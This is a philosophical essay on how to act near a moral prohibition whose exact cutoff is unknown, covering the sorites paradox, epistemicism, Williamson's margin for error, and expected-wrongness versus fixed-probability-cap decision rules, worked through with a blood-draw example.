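# Acting near a forbidden line whose exact position is unknown: weighing expected wrongness

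## An exact line that nobody can locate

Drawing one millilitre of blood from a person for a test is permissible, but drawing 5,000 millilitres is wrong because that is roughly all the blood an adult has. If the amount increases from one to the other a millilitre at a time, it is hard to believe that any single millilitre makes a permissible draw wrong. The philosopher Roy Sorensen devised this series. Constantinescu presents it with these numbers in *Moral Vagueness*, and Williams uses it in *Indeterminate Oughts* as evidence that even very general moral words, including "permissible", have unclear cases.

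Many prohibitions allow a little of something and forbid a lot, with the change coming somewhere along a scale. Asgeirsson's *The Influence of the Sorites Paradox in Practical Philosophy* describes Timothy Endicott's example of a law that requires the state to prosecute defendants "within a reasonable time". One more day never seems to make a delay unreasonable, yet some delays are plainly too long. People who act near such a line often have a good reason to go further (a larger blood draw, for example, allows more tests), so they must choose where to stop without knowing where the line is.

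### The sorites paradox and epistemicism

The puzzle behind these examples is the sorites paradox, which historians usually credit to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the 4th century BC. Its name comes from *soros*, the Greek for "heap". One grain of wheat is not a heap, and adding one grain never seems to make a heap out of something that wasn't one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) gives three conditions for a paradox of this type. The series must be ordered by the quantity that decides whether the word applies, neighbours in the series must differ only slightly, and the word must be true of the first member and false of the last. The blood series meets all three. If drawing 1 ml is permissible, and drawing *n* + 1 ml is permissible whenever drawing *n* ml is, then after 4,999 steps we conclude that drawing 5,000 ml is permissible. The same argument also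 works downwards, from the wrongness of drawing 5,000 ml to the wrongness of drawing 1 ml.

Some part of the argument must be rejected. Rejecting the starting point, by saying that even 1 ml is wrong, is a poor solution because, as Asgeirsson points out, the same move works against every such series and would leave nothing permissible. It seems better to reject one of the steps. If 1 ml is permissible and 5,000 ml is not, then by ordinary logic there is a smallest amount that is not permissible, and one millilitre less is permissible, so the step between those two amounts is false.

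Epistemicists accept this result. Wright (1994), in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, rejects their view but describes it clearly as the claim that the series has a last case to which the concept applies, that the next case falls outside it, and that we do not and cannot know where this happens. For an epistemicist, vagueness is that ignorance. Dougherty, in *Vagueness and Indeterminacy in Ethics*, quotes an early moral version of the idea from Samuel Clarke, who in 1704–5 compared right and wrong to two colours that run into each other so gradually that even a skilled eye cannot find the boundary, although the colours themselves are entirely different.

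Other theories attribute the vagueness to the world itself or to our language, which may never have settled what "permissible" covers. *Moral Vagueness and Epistemicism* (Hawthorne 2022) defends the epistemicist account of moral words. Watson (2026) proposes a revised epistemicism with no single boundary, in which the cases where a word applies are scattered along the scale. The standard version has exactly one boundary, the cutoff *C*. Acts up to *C* are permissible and acts beyond it are forbidden.

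### Why nobody can find the line

Better measurement does not help locate the line. A doctor could measure the draw to the microlitre and know everything about the patient's health, and still not know which amount is the last permissible one. An epistemicist needs to explain why, and the best-known explanation is Timothy Williamson's.

It starts from a condition on knowledge in general, which philosophers call safety. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge*, a person knows something only if they could not easily have believed it falsely. Someone who glances at a jar and guesses that it holds 412 sweets may be right. But they would have made the same guess if it held 411, because the jar would have looked the same, so they do not know that it holds 412.

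In the jar example, the nearby error comes from a difference in the world (one sweet fewer). Williamson, in *Reply to Yli-Vakkuri*, holds that what blocks knowledge in borderline cases of vagueness is nearby errors that come from small differences in meaning. If "Jack is bald" is true, the same sentence could be false in a similar situation because Jack has more hair there. It could also be false with his hair unchanged, because speakers use "bald" very slightly differently and the word therefore expresses a slightly stricter standard, which Williamson writes as "bald*".

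In the blood case, suppose *C* is 612 ml, and a doctor correctly judges that drawing 612 ml is permissible. On this account, the meaning of "permissible" depends on how a whole community uses the word. If some distant speakers had used it slightly more strictly, the cutoff would have been 611 ml. The doctor, unaware of the difference, would have made the same judgement in the same words and been wrong. Because the judgement could so easily have been false, it is not knowledge, even though it is true. Studying usage does not solve this, because nobody can survey all of a community's dispositions to use a word, and nobody knows the rule by which those dispositions fix a boundary.

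Why bring in meaning at all? Dorr (2005), in *Williamson on Epistemicism*, explains the reason. An ordinary principle of this type says that if someone knows that *P*, then *P* holds in all sufficiently similar situations. That cannot explain ignorance of a necessary truth, such as whether 100 grains can make a heap, because a necessary truth holds in every situation, similar or not. Williamson therefore needs a condition on the judgement: whoever knows something by making a particular judgement would also have judged truly in any sufficiently similar situation in which they made it. (Not all epistemicists explain the ignorance this way. Sorensen appeals to gaps in what makes statements true, an alternative that Williamson (2007), in *Knowledge within the margin for error*, criticises.)

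For a series of acts, this yields what Williamson calls a margin-for-error principle. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, if someone knows that a word applies to one thing, then it also applies to anything that differs only incrementally on the relevant scale. So a doctor can know that *n* ml is permissible only if *n* + 1 ml is permissible too. With *C* at 612 ml, the doctor cannot know that 612 ml is permissible. More generally, if knowledge needs a margin of *m* millilitres, the largest draw anyone could know to be permissible is *C* − *m*. Draws between *C* − *m* and *C* are permissible, but nobody can know that they are. Williamson, in a passage that Constantinescu quotes, describes such cases as a "buffer zone". By the same reasoning, draws in a range just above *C* are wrong, but nobody can know that they are.

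Mahtani (2008) argues in *Williamson on inexact knowledge* that the principle does not govern all inexact knowledge, because Williamson's argument for it fails where the quantity stays the same in all the nearby cases.

### What the margin leaves open

The principle does not imply that the buffer zone is a safety margin in the engineer's sense, which a careful person would stay out of.

Constantinescu gives the example of Abe, a psychotherapist who has promised to spend Saturday with his family when Ben, a patient in crisis, calls. Spending an hour with Ben is clearly permissible, and spending eight hours is clearly not. Suppose the line falls at exactly four hours, so that staying one nanosecond longer is wrong. Abe cannot know this, but he still has to leave at some point. Constantinescu remarks that people facing such choices often have to decide based on what they believe about the facts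 because they don't know them.

The margin alone doesn't determine when Abe should leave. Its width depends on how easily the boundary of "permissible" could have fallen elsewhere, and it would be just as wide if overstaying caused mild annoyance at home as if it ended his marriage. A sensible leaving time presumably depends on how bad overstaying would be. Every act in the buffer zone below the cutoff is also permissible, so someone who never acts without knowing that the act is permissible will pass up some acts that have nothing wrong with them. Perhaps that is worth accepting, but such a rule needs its own ethical argument, which the margin-for-error principle does not supply.

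The principle also does not give the chance that an act is wrong. In *Probability and Danger*, Williamson (2009) holds that safety depends on which errors are close possibilities, not on how probable they are, and that in extreme cases people can know truths that are objectively improbable. So if Abe does not know that a third hour is permissible, that does not imply any particular chance of its being wrong, whether 1% or 60%.

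### Putting numbers on the doubt

For that, Abe needs degrees of belief, or credences, which are numbers from 0 (certain that something is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). Williams points out that if epistemicism is right, doubt about a borderline case is "quotidian" uncertainty, the same kind people have about the weather or about whether they made a promise at a party last year. Any theory of how to act under everyday doubt then covers borderline cases too. Such a theory gives what Williams calls the "decision-ought", which is what a person should do given their limited information rather than all the facts.

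In an invented example, a doctor can draw from 100 to 1,000 ml, in steps of 100. She is certain that 300 ml is permissible and that 1,000 ml is wrong, and she spreads her credence over the possible cutoffs in between.

| Draw *x* | Credence that *x* is the last permissible draw | *F*(*x*): chance that *x* is over the line |
|---|---|---|
| 100 ml | 0% | 0% |
| 200 ml | 0% | 0% |
| 300 ml | 5% | 0% |
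| 400 ml | 10% | 5% |
| 500 ml | 20% | 15% |
| 600 ml | 30% | 35% |
| 700 ml | 20% | 65% |
| 800 ml | 10% | 85% |
| 900 ml | 5% | 95% |
| 1,000 ml | 0% | 100% |

The middle column is her credence distribution. The right-hand column, *F*(*x*), is the probability that the cutoff lies below *x*, and each entry is the sum of the middle-column figures in the rows above it. For example, a draw of 500 ml is over the line if the last permissible draw is 300 ml (5%) or 400 ml (10%), so *F*(500) is 15%.

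On a continuous scale there are too many possible cutoffs for each to have its own percentage, so a density, *f*(*x*), replaces the middle column. The probability that the cutoff falls in a short stretch starting at *x* is roughly *f*(*x*) times the length of the stretch, which makes *f* the slope of *F*. The difference between them matters for decisions because *F* can be high where *f* is low. Going from 600 to 700 ml adds 30 percentage points to the doctor's chance of crossing the line, the largest jump in the table. Going from 900 to 1,000 ml adds only 5, although by then she is almost certainly over the line already.

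The cutoff is sharp in every possibility the doctor considers. The draws up to it are permissible, and the next one is wrong. The right-hand column climbs gradually only because she doesn't know which possibility is real. With finer steps, the climb would become a smooth curve.

The last tool is expected value, the average of an act's possible values, weighted by how likely each is. A ticket with a one-in-ten chance of winning £50 has an expected value of £5. This average leaves out some things that people care about. Hansson (2005), in *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*, compares a 1 in 1,000 chance that 1,000 people die with a 1 in 10 chance that 10 people die. The expected number of deaths is one in both cases, yet there are moral reasons to treat one as more serious, and defenders of precaution give special weight to the large, improbable accident. *Philosophical Perspectives on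 Risk* also distinguishes several senses of "risk", including the probability of an unwanted event and the expected value of that event, and one of these can be low while the other is high.

The table assumes that the doctor has exact credences, but some philosophers whom Williams discusses think that a person in her position should suspend judgement or have a range of credences rather than a single figure. It also assumes that her doubt about the cutoff belongs in an average. Williams thinks that doubt about facts belongs there and doubt about basic moral values does not. Suppose an outcome is worth 1 if it has some borderline feature and 0 if it lacks it, and an agent's credence is split evenly. If the doubt is factual, the expected value is 0.5, and an alternative worth 0.8 is better. If the doubt is about values, the outcome is worth either 1 or 0, and the agent cannot tell whether the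 alternative is better. Williams leans towards counting doubt about the cutoff as factual if epistemicism is true, but knows of no compelling argument either way.

### How far back to stay

Suppose every extra 100 ml lets the doctor run another useful test. Her credence about where the line falls centres on 600 ml, so stopping at 400 ml leaves a safety distance of 200 ml. Is that too much or too little?

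She might weigh the value of the tests against the expected wrongness of each draw, which is the chance that it crosses the line multiplied by how wrong crossing would be. She would continue for as long as the next test is worth more than the expected wrongness it adds, so where she stops depends on what the tests are worth and how bad it is to cross. Or she might adopt a probability cap, a fixed limit on the chance of crossing. A cap of 10% permits 400 ml and forbids 500 ml, however useful the next test would be.

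Both methods rely on the right-hand column of the table. Some philosophers would say that this column measures nothing, because there is no hidden cutoff for the doctor to have credences about. Perhaps draws become gradually more wrong as they get larger, or perhaps for some range of volumes there is no fact about whether a draw is wrong. In either case, her hesitation at 600 ml would not come from uncertainty about a cutoff, so more information about where a line falls could not relieve it.

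## The case for weighing the chance of crossing against the benefit

Suppose there is a hidden cutoff, and the doctor hesitates at 600 ml because she doesn't know which side of it she is on. The case for weighing starts from the thought that she can handle this doubt as people handle other doubts, by asking how likely she is to be over the cutoff and what is at stake if she is.

### Borderline cases as ordinary uncertainty

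Williams compares two voters. One can't remember whether she promised someone her vote at a party. The other remembers every word, but her words were ambiguous and she was fairly drunk, so what happened is a borderline case of promising. If epistemicism is true, there is a fact about whether each voter promised, and neither knows it. Williams sees no clear reason why the source of the doubt should matter, just as it doesn't matter whether a doubt comes from an unreliable witness or a poor memory. If the two voters have the same credences, they should act in the same way.

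He admits this sounds odd at first. People who are uncertain ordinarily wonder, hope and look for evidence, which seems out of place for someone who knows there is no fact to find. The epistemicist replies that there is a fact. Even so, Hawthorne thinks long deliberation has little point in a borderline case, because a person who knows the case is borderline also knows she won't discover the answer.

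Constantinescu and Dougherty both worry that an unknowable moral fact could not guide action, as moral facts are supposed to. Hawthorne answers that people can fear something they cannot know, have a high credence in it and guard against it. A doctor who can never know that 650 ml is too much can still think it quite likely, and stop earlier for that reason.

The reduction to ordinary uncertainty also doesn't depend on Williamson's account of why the line is hidden. Williams doubts that account in the case of "permissible" because of a thought experiment by the philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons. On Twin Earth, people apply "permissible" to acts that fit Kant's categorical imperative, while on Earth, we suppose, the word tracks some property to do with consequences. Visitors from Earth would think that the locals disagreed with them about what is permissible, not that they meant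 something else by the word. So the meaning of "permissible" seems to stay the same through large changes in usage, whereas on Williamson's account it should shift with tiny ones.

Hawthorne argues that if the meaning is stable in this way because the word picks out one natural property, then our ignorance of the boundary is plain ignorance, like not knowing a rod's length to the nearest nanometre. It would not count as vagueness on Williamson's account. The doctor would still be uncertain about a fact. Williams himself prefers a theory he developed with the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes, in which the world itself is unsettled but the right attitude is still ordinary uncertainty, like uncertainty about whether floods will stop tomorrow's trains. The reduction requires only one of these theories to be true.

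### Why the more probable answer is not enough

Under ordinary uncertainty, people should not always do whatever is most likely to be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* explains why with a case by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Jill, a doctor, is treating John for a minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill him, but Jill can't tell which is which. She should clearly prescribe A, although it is the one drug that is certain not to be the best.

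Expected value gives the same answer. If a full cure is worth 100, a partial cure 90 and John's death −100, then B and C each have an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0, while A has an expected value of 90.

The reasoning also works when the danger is improbable. Sepielli, in *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, imagines a 1-in-1,000 chance that an asteroid will wipe out humanity, and a million-dollar device that would deflect it. We should obviously build the device, even though the money will almost certainly turn out to have been wasted.

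The doctor in the blood example puts the chance that drawing 600 ml crosses the line at 35%, so by her estimate the draw is probably permissible. That isn't enough to justify it, because she also has to consider how bad crossing would be and how much benefit the last 100 ml would add.

### From a sharp line to a smooth cost

Suppose that each further unit along the scale brings a benefit *b*, and that crossing the cutoff is a wrong of size *K*, however far past it the act goes. If the agent knew the cutoff *C*, the cost of going to *x* would be a step: nothing up to *C*, and *K* beyond it. She doesn't know *C*, so she averages over all the steps there might be, giving each the weight of her credence in it. The result is *K* multiplied by the probability that *C* lies below *x*. The act at *x* is therefore worth

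*V*(*x*) = *bx* − *K*·*F*(*x*).

The second term is the expected wrongness, and it rises as gradually as *F*(*x*) does.

In the doctor's case, suppose each 100 ml is worth 1 (one more useful test) and crossing the line is a wrong of size 12.

| Draw | Benefit | Chance of crossing | Expected wrongness | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 ml | 3 | 0% | 0 | 3.0 |
| 400 ml | 4 | 5% | 0.6 | 3.4 |
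| 500 ml | 5 | 15% | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 600 ml | 6 | 35% | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| 700 ml | 7 | 65% | 7.8 | −0.8 |
| 800 ml | 8 | 85% | 10.2 | −2.2 |
| 900 ml | 9 | 95% | 11.4 | −2.4 |
| 1,000 ml | 10 | 100% | 12.0 | −2.0 |

She should stop at 400 ml. Going from 300 to 400 ml adds 0.6 of expected wrongness for a test worth 1, but going on to 500 ml adds another 1.2 for a test worth the same.

On a continuous scale, a small step of length *h* brings a benefit of *bh* and adds about *K*·*f*(*x*)·*h* of expected wrongness. The agent goes on while the benefit is larger and stops where the two are equal:

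*b* = *K*·*f*(*x*).

If the density has a single peak, this equation usually has two solutions, one on each side of the peak. Only the solution on the rising side is a good place to stop, because there the next step costs more than *b*. On the falling side the next step costs less than *b*, since most of the places where the line might be are already behind the agent, and stopping there is worse than stopping a little earlier or a little later. The doctor's table has the same shape. Its lowest value is at 900 ml, and the last step to 1,000 ml slightly improves matters. (If the scale went on far enough, the benefits would eventually outbid the fixed penalty, which becomes a serious problem for an agent that can search a long way along it.)

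*Legal Uncertainty as a Welfare Enhancing Screen* (Lang, 2016) examines a similar effect in law, where firms don't know exactly where the threshold of legality lies. This uncertainty raises the probability of conviction for firms below the threshold, so even a firm acting legally risks conviction if it goes near the line.

### How far back the agent stops

To turn the stopping condition into a distance, we need a shape for the credence distribution. The usual first choice is the normal distribution, or bell curve, with its centre at *μ* and a standard deviation *σ* that measures its spread. At a distance *d* below the centre, its density is

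*f* = (1 / (*σ*√(2π))) · e^(−*d*²/(2*σ*²)).

Setting *K*·*f* equal to *b* and rearranging gives

e^(−*d*²/(2*σ*²)) = *bσ*√(2π) / *K*.

Taking logarithms and solving for *d* then gives the safety distance:

*d* = *σ*√(2 ln(*K* / (*bσ*√(2π)))).

Suppose the agent's credence about the line's position is normal, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation *σ* of 10. Each unit the agent advances is worth 1, and crossing is a wrong of size 1,000. Then *σ*√(2π) is about 25.07, and 1,000/25.07 is about 39.9, whose natural logarithm is 3.69. The square root of twice that is 2.72, and multiplying by *σ* gives a *d* of about 27. The agent therefore stops near 73, where the chance of having crossed is about 0.3%.

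| Stop at | Chance of having crossed | Expected wrongness | Cost of going one unit further | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.003% | 0.03 | 0.01 | 60.0 |
| 70 | 0.13% | 1.3 | 0.4 | 68.7 |
| 73 | 0.35% | 3.5 | 1.0 | 69.5 |
| 75 | 0.62% | 6.2 | 1.8 | 68.8 |
| 80 | 2.3% | 22.8 | 5.4 | 57.2 |
| 90 | 15.9% | 158.7 | 24.2 | −68.7 |
| 100 | 50% | 500 | 39.9 | −400 |

(The fourth column is the rate at which expected wrongness is rising at that point, *K*·*f*(*x*).)

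In the table, the agent gives up more than a quarter of the scale below her best guess to avoid a wrong that she very probably would not have committed at 80 either. The exact stopping point hardly matters between 70 and 75, where she loses less than one unit of value compared with the best choice. Going too far leads to a much greater loss than stopping too early. Stopping 13 units too early, at 60, loses about 10 units of value, while going 17 units too far, to 90, loses about 138.

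The formula gives no stopping point if *K* is smaller than *bσ*√(2π), about 25 in this example. The logarithm is then negative, and even the most dangerous step adds less expected wrongness than benefit. The formula also assumes a bell curve, and a distribution with heavier tails would give a different distance.

### When the cost jumps after all

Expected wrongness rises smoothly only because the agent's credence is spread smoothly. Suppose she gives a probability of 2% to the cutoff being at exactly 70 and spreads the other 98% as before. If the cutoff is at 70, acting at 70 is permissible but going any further is not, so expected wrongness jumps by 20 units just past 70. Going on from 70 to 73 would have gained her less than one unit, so she stops at exactly 70.

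A much smaller lump, a credence of one in a thousand, would also stop her at 70, because she has so little to gain between 70 and 73. Further back, the lump has to be bigger. At 60 she still has about 9.6 units to gain by going on, so it would take a credence of about 1% to stop her. With anything less, she would accept the extra risk and carry on to about 73.

Someone might have a lump like this if a court or a committee fixed the line, since it may well have chosen a round number. There could also be a natural boundary at some point on the scale. Hawthorne discusses the idea that some moral words work like "orangutan", which refers to a biological kind even if people's use of the word doesn't fit that kind perfectly. Someone who thought wrongness followed such a boundary, and had a guess about where it was, would have reason to concentrate credence there.

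That idea also bears on whether the penalty should be flat. Under a flat penalty, wrongness jumps from zero to *K* at the cutoff, like a cliff. Hawthorne examines such cliffs with a case from the philosopher Miriam Schoenfield, in which Darryl is watching his two-year-old daughter in a park and may look away for a second but not for five minutes. Hawthorne asks whether the admiration or blame Darryl deserves changes suddenly at the last permissible moment. If the boundary of "permissible" is a natural one, Hawthorne finds a cliff easy to accept. If it is one of many nearby boundaries that the word could easily have had, as Williamson thinks, Hawthorne is more tempted to say that admiration and blame change along a curve.

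This is a problem for the flat-penalty model, because the theory that best explains why the line is hidden also makes a cliff at the line less likely. Hawthorne thinks an epistemicist can still defend the cliff by holding that the whole point of calling an act wrong is to mark a significant difference in how to respond to it, though he regards the question as open. Someone who prefers the curve can replace *K* with a graduated penalty, which changes the stopping point but not the method.

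### Does wrongness have a unit?

The example needed a number for how wrong it is to cross. Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, doubts that such a number would measure anything. He criticizes what he calls the multiplicative model, which brings risk into ethics by multiplying some value by a probability. He thinks this makes sense if morality is about producing as much of some value as possible, as an investor tries to make as much money as possible. But many deontologists, who hold that some acts are wrong whatever good they would do, don't think of morality that way. If lying is wrong because it expresses disrespect, it doesn't follow that an act with a 10% chance of being a lie expresses a tenth of the disrespect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that Kantian ethics sorts acts into those that satisfy the categorical imperative and those that violate it, and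 doesn't imply that murder is ten times as wrong as lying.

In one of Tenenbaum's cases, a driver wants to take a truck across farmland where children might be playing and where he wouldn't see them. If this is impermissible when few children are around, it can't become permissible in the school holidays, when there are more. So Tenenbaum agrees that an act gets no easier to justify as the chance of crossing the line rises, but he rejects the claim that a product of wrongness and probability explains this.

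One reply is that the model needs only the ratio of *K* to *b*, not a separate unit of wrongness. If both double, the safety distance stays the same. Setting *K* at 1,000 when *b* is 1 means that the agent would accept a 1% chance of crossing for more than 10 units of benefit, but not for less. She can find her own figure by asking herself how much benefit it would take for her to accept that chance. Some moral theories already contain such a ratio. If a theory forbids killing an innocent person except to save 1,000 or more, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests modelling it by making killing 1,000 times as bad as letting someone die.

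Representation theorems in decision theory provide a more general version of this reply. They show that if a pattern of permissible and impermissible choices among risky options obeys certain axioms, then there are numbers, called utilities, such that the permissible options are exactly those with the highest expected utility. One axiom, continuity, requires that an impermissible choice remain impermissible if the probabilities change very slightly. The utilities summarise the pattern, so wrongness doesn't have to be measured first. They also needn't be proportional to wrongness. An agent who is especially averse to the risk of doing something very wrong can give such an act a lower utility than its wrongness alone would suggest.

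Tenenbaum objects to one of the axioms, a form of continuity on which, as the risk of an act falls, there is a precise point at which it becomes permissible. He imagines someone who could shoot an attacker but would very probably hit a bystander running into the line of fire. Aiming a millimetre to one side would make it slightly less likely that the bullet hits her. On the multiplicative model, there must be some case in which a difference that small makes an impermissible shot permissible, which seems absurd. He thinks seriously endangering a bystander and exposing her to a trivial risk are different kinds of act, with a vague boundary between them.

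This objection is weaker against an epistemicist. She already believes that one millilitre can make a permissible draw wrong, so she has little reason to object if a tiny change in risk does something similar. Tenenbaum can avoid both results by saying that permissibility is indeterminate in the middle of the range, or that it depends on which other options are available, but he would then also be giving up the hidden line.

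Another of his cases seems harder to answer. Three people are drowning in one bay and three in another, and a rescuer in a boat can reach only one group. Her chance of arriving in time is 98% for the nearer group and 97% for the other. Tenenbaum thinks she may flip a coin to give both groups a fair chance, but under the model she should go to the nearer bay. He points out that the coin flip seems just as acceptable with 20 people in each bay, when the expected loss from choosing the worse bay has grown from 0.03 lives to 0.2. This counts against replying that the two options are too close to tell apart. He also notes that, for many deontologists, a person may give up dinner to save one stranger, and may go to dinner instead of saving two, but may not save one instead of two. The theorems require a single ranking from better to worse, and these permissions don't fit into one.

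So there is good reason to doubt that one scale of utilities can capture all of a deontological morality. The model of the hidden line requires less than that. The doctor's options all lie on one scale and differ only in their benefit and their chance of crossing. If she thinks some benefits justify some small risk, she is already trading benefit against risk, and *K* is the rate at which she does so.

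She could refuse to accept any chance of crossing the line in exchange for a benefit, which amounts to making *K* infinite. But the bell curve never reaches zero, so every act would carry some chance of an infinite wrong, and she would have to stay as far from the line as she could. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the demand to minimise the chance of a violation no matter what else is lost as implausibly fanatical. Driving a friend to the airport is permissible, even though it carries some risk of killing a pedestrian.

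The trading rate may also be unsettled. Williams describes someone who has to choose between donating to a charity for homeless people and one for the arts, and can't say which is better. If the two options had the same expected value, adding a penny to one donation would decide the matter, but as the philosopher Ruth Chang has argued, it doesn't. Williams takes this as a reason to doubt that ordinary uncertainty is the right model for comparing very different values, and useful tests and wronging a patient might be as hard to compare as art and homelessness. The doctor would then have a range for *K* instead of a single figure. In the example above, a range from 500 to 2,000 gives stopping points between about 70 and 76, which is still useful.

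### Is the doubt about facts or about values?

The model also averages over the agent's doubt about the cutoff. Williams would allow this only if the doubt is factual. In his example, a certain value of 0.8 beats an expected value of 0.5. But if the doubt is normative, that is, about what is valuable, there is no expected value to compare with the 0.8.

If doubt about the cutoff is normative and Williams is right to leave such doubt out, then the calculation should not include *F*(*x*). An act is worth *bx* if it is permissible and *bx* − *K* if it isn't. As long as *K* is more than the agent could gain by going past the line, she ought to go exactly as far as *C*. This leaves no safety distance, and she can't follow the instruction because she doesn't know where *C* is.

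Williams offers a reason to leave out normative doubt. When someone presses a button that might give everybody a headache or might put good food on the table, she knows how good each result would be and is unsure only which will happen. Williams thinks she ought to maximise expected objective value. Her beliefs about what the button will do affect that expectation, but how good each result is doesn't depend on what she believes. He connects this with the view that moral ignorance is no excuse, or at least that it should be treated differently from ignorance of fact.

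He then considers reasons for treating doubt about a cutoff as normative and reasons for treating it as factual. The doctor might know every physical detail of a 612 ml draw and still not know whether it is wrong. This makes her doubt look normative, as though she were choosing between two complete accounts of what is valuable. On the other hand, she knows the moral principle and is unsure only how it applies. We can treat "612 ml, which is too much" and "612 ml, which is not too much" as two different outcomes, each with a value that she knows. Her doubt is then about which outcome the draw would produce, which is a question of fact.

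Redescribing the outcomes can't by itself settle the matter, because the same method would turn almost any moral doubt into a factual one. Williams's stronger point is that the agent already knows the principle, unlike someone who wonders whether pleasure in a perfect virtual-reality simulation is worth as much as pleasure shared with real people.

Many lines don't raise the problem. When the vague word comes from a promise rather than from morality itself, Williams counts the doubt as factual. Abe the psychotherapist knows he ought to keep his promise to spend Saturday with his family, and is unsure only whether a third hour with his patient breaks it. The same seems to hold for a state that must prosecute "within a reasonable time". The blood example is less clear, because the vague word there is "permissible".

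The doctor's doubt may still count if it is normative. The philosophers Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman agree with Williams that it doesn't, and Weatherson argues that someone who adjusts her conduct to her moral doubts cares about rightness as such instead of the things that matter, such as the patient. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many others find it implausible that such doubt doesn't count, because we don't know the true moral principles and have to decide somehow. An act with a 51% chance of being slightly wrong seems better than one with a 49% chance of being an atrocity.

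Sepielli defends treating moral doubt much like factual doubt, and answers two worries that would otherwise apply to the cutoff. One is that a basic moral claim is necessarily true or necessarily false, so giving it a probability of 35% makes no sense. He replies that considerations can support a moral claim without proving it. For example, if simpler theories are more likely to be true, then utilitarianism's simplicity makes it somewhat more probable but still leaves plenty of doubt.

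The other worry is that rival moral theories have no common scale on which to compare, for example, the wrong of a killing under a theory that absolutely forbids it with the loss of four lives under utilitarianism. Sepielli's answer begins with a student who comes to suspect that factory farming is as bad as cruelty to people. She thinks that factory farming might be very bad, not that cruelty to people might be less bad than she had supposed. Her view of cruelty to people stays fixed as her credence changes, and this gives the two theories she is considering a common scale. Sepielli concedes that a shared ranking of acts would not be enough, because two theories can rank the same acts in the same order, with the same proportions between them, and still differ in how much is at stake overall. The particular pair of theories she has in mind fixes the scale.

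The doctor's case is easier than the student's. If the doctor starts to suspect that the line is at 500 ml rather than 600, she concludes that a 600 ml draw might be wrong, but she doesn't change her mind about how bad it would be to take 5,000 ml or what the tests are worth. Her hypotheses about the cutoff all have the same *b* and *K* and differ only in which draws incur the penalty. So if normative doubt counts at all, it leads to the same formula as factual doubt. The doctor loses her safety distance only if her doubt is normative and such doubt has no bearing on what she ought to do.

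## The case for a fixed limit on the chance of crossing

In the doctor's table, each 100 ml of blood was worth 1 and crossing the line was a wrong of size 12, so she stopped at 400 ml. If the tests become more useful, so that each 100 ml is worth 3, the same calculation favours drawing 1,000 ml. The benefit is 30 and the expected wrongness is 12, so the net value is 18, which is higher than for any other draw. But the doctor is certain that drawing 1,000 ml is wrong. She could decide that 12 was too low a figure for wronging a patient and raise it, but for any finite figure, sufficiently useful tests would still make the calculation favour a draw she is certain is wrong.

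Absolutists think a prohibition should not work like this, because they hold that some kinds of act are wrong however much good they would do. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, gives the example of the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who thought it always wrong to knowingly punish someone for a crime he did not commit. On a view like hers, avoiding the wrong has lexical priority over producing benefits, which means that no quantity of benefits can make up for committing the wrong.

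That rules out 1,000 ml but leaves open what the doctor should do at 600 ml, where she puts the chance of crossing at 35%. Huemer, who rejects absolutism, thinks an absolutist has three possible answers: refuse any act that might be forbidden, refuse only acts that are certain to be forbidden, or set a limit somewhere in between.

### Refusing any chance

The first answer dates back to at least the 17th century. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Jansenists, a strict Catholic movement, held that people should avoid actions with even a small probability of being wrong.

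This rule is workable for the doctor. She is certain that 300 ml is permissible and has some doubt about every larger draw, so she stops at 300 ml. With the tests at their original value of 1, she loses only 0.4 by stopping there instead of at 400 ml. Whenever the doubtful zone has a definite lower end, an agent with zero tolerance can stop there without needing a figure for how wrong crossing would be.

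What zero tolerance permits, however, depends entirely on the lower end of the credence distribution. If the doctor came to think there was a one-in-a-million chance that the cutoff was at 200 ml, she would have to go back to 200 ml. In the base example, the credence distribution is a bell curve centred on 100 with a standard deviation of 10, so it has no lower end. Zero tolerance forbids going even to 50, where the chance of having crossed is about 1 in 3.5 million. The agent could treat positions below some point as impossible, but her conduct would then depend entirely on where she set that point, in the part of the curve she knows least about.

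Huemer thinks most real cases are like the bell curve, because almost nothing has a probability of exactly zero. Anything a person does might break a promise she has forgotten making. If breaking promises is absolutely wrong and she must never risk it, she is not permitted to do anything.

An absolutist might look for certainty in the agent's intentions instead. Some think that only intentional harm is absolutely forbidden, and a pilot who bombs a military target may know for certain that he does not intend to kill civilians, even if he can't be sure that none will die. Huemer replies that the pilot might have unconscious intentions, and that the problem returns when someone intends to harm a particular person who may or may not be innocent. In any case, this approach doesn't help the doctor, because she intends to draw 600 ml and is unsure whether that amount is too much.

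Zero tolerance also makes it difficult to compare risky acts. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, points out that if a violation has infinite negative value, every act with any chance of a violation has the same infinitely negative expected value, even one certain to be a violation. An agent who set *K* at infinity would therefore have no reason to prefer stopping at 50 to stopping at 150. She can avoid this by ranking acts first by their chance of crossing and using benefits only to break ties, but then she must again retreat as far from the line as she can.

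### A limit in between

Refusing only acts that are sure to cross the line is no better. In the doctor's table, only the 1,000 ml draw is sure to cross it, so this rule would let her take 900 ml, with a 95% chance of wronging the patient, if the tests were useful enough. If the line's position follows a bell curve, the chance of crossing never reaches 100%, so the prohibition would never apply.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that an absolutist might have different probability caps for different prohibitions. A cap doesn't require a value for *K*, so it suits people who share Tenenbaum's doubt that wrongness comes in quantities that we can multiply by a probability. It also doesn't change when benefits grow, so a cap of 10% still limits the doctor to 400 ml when each test is worth 3.

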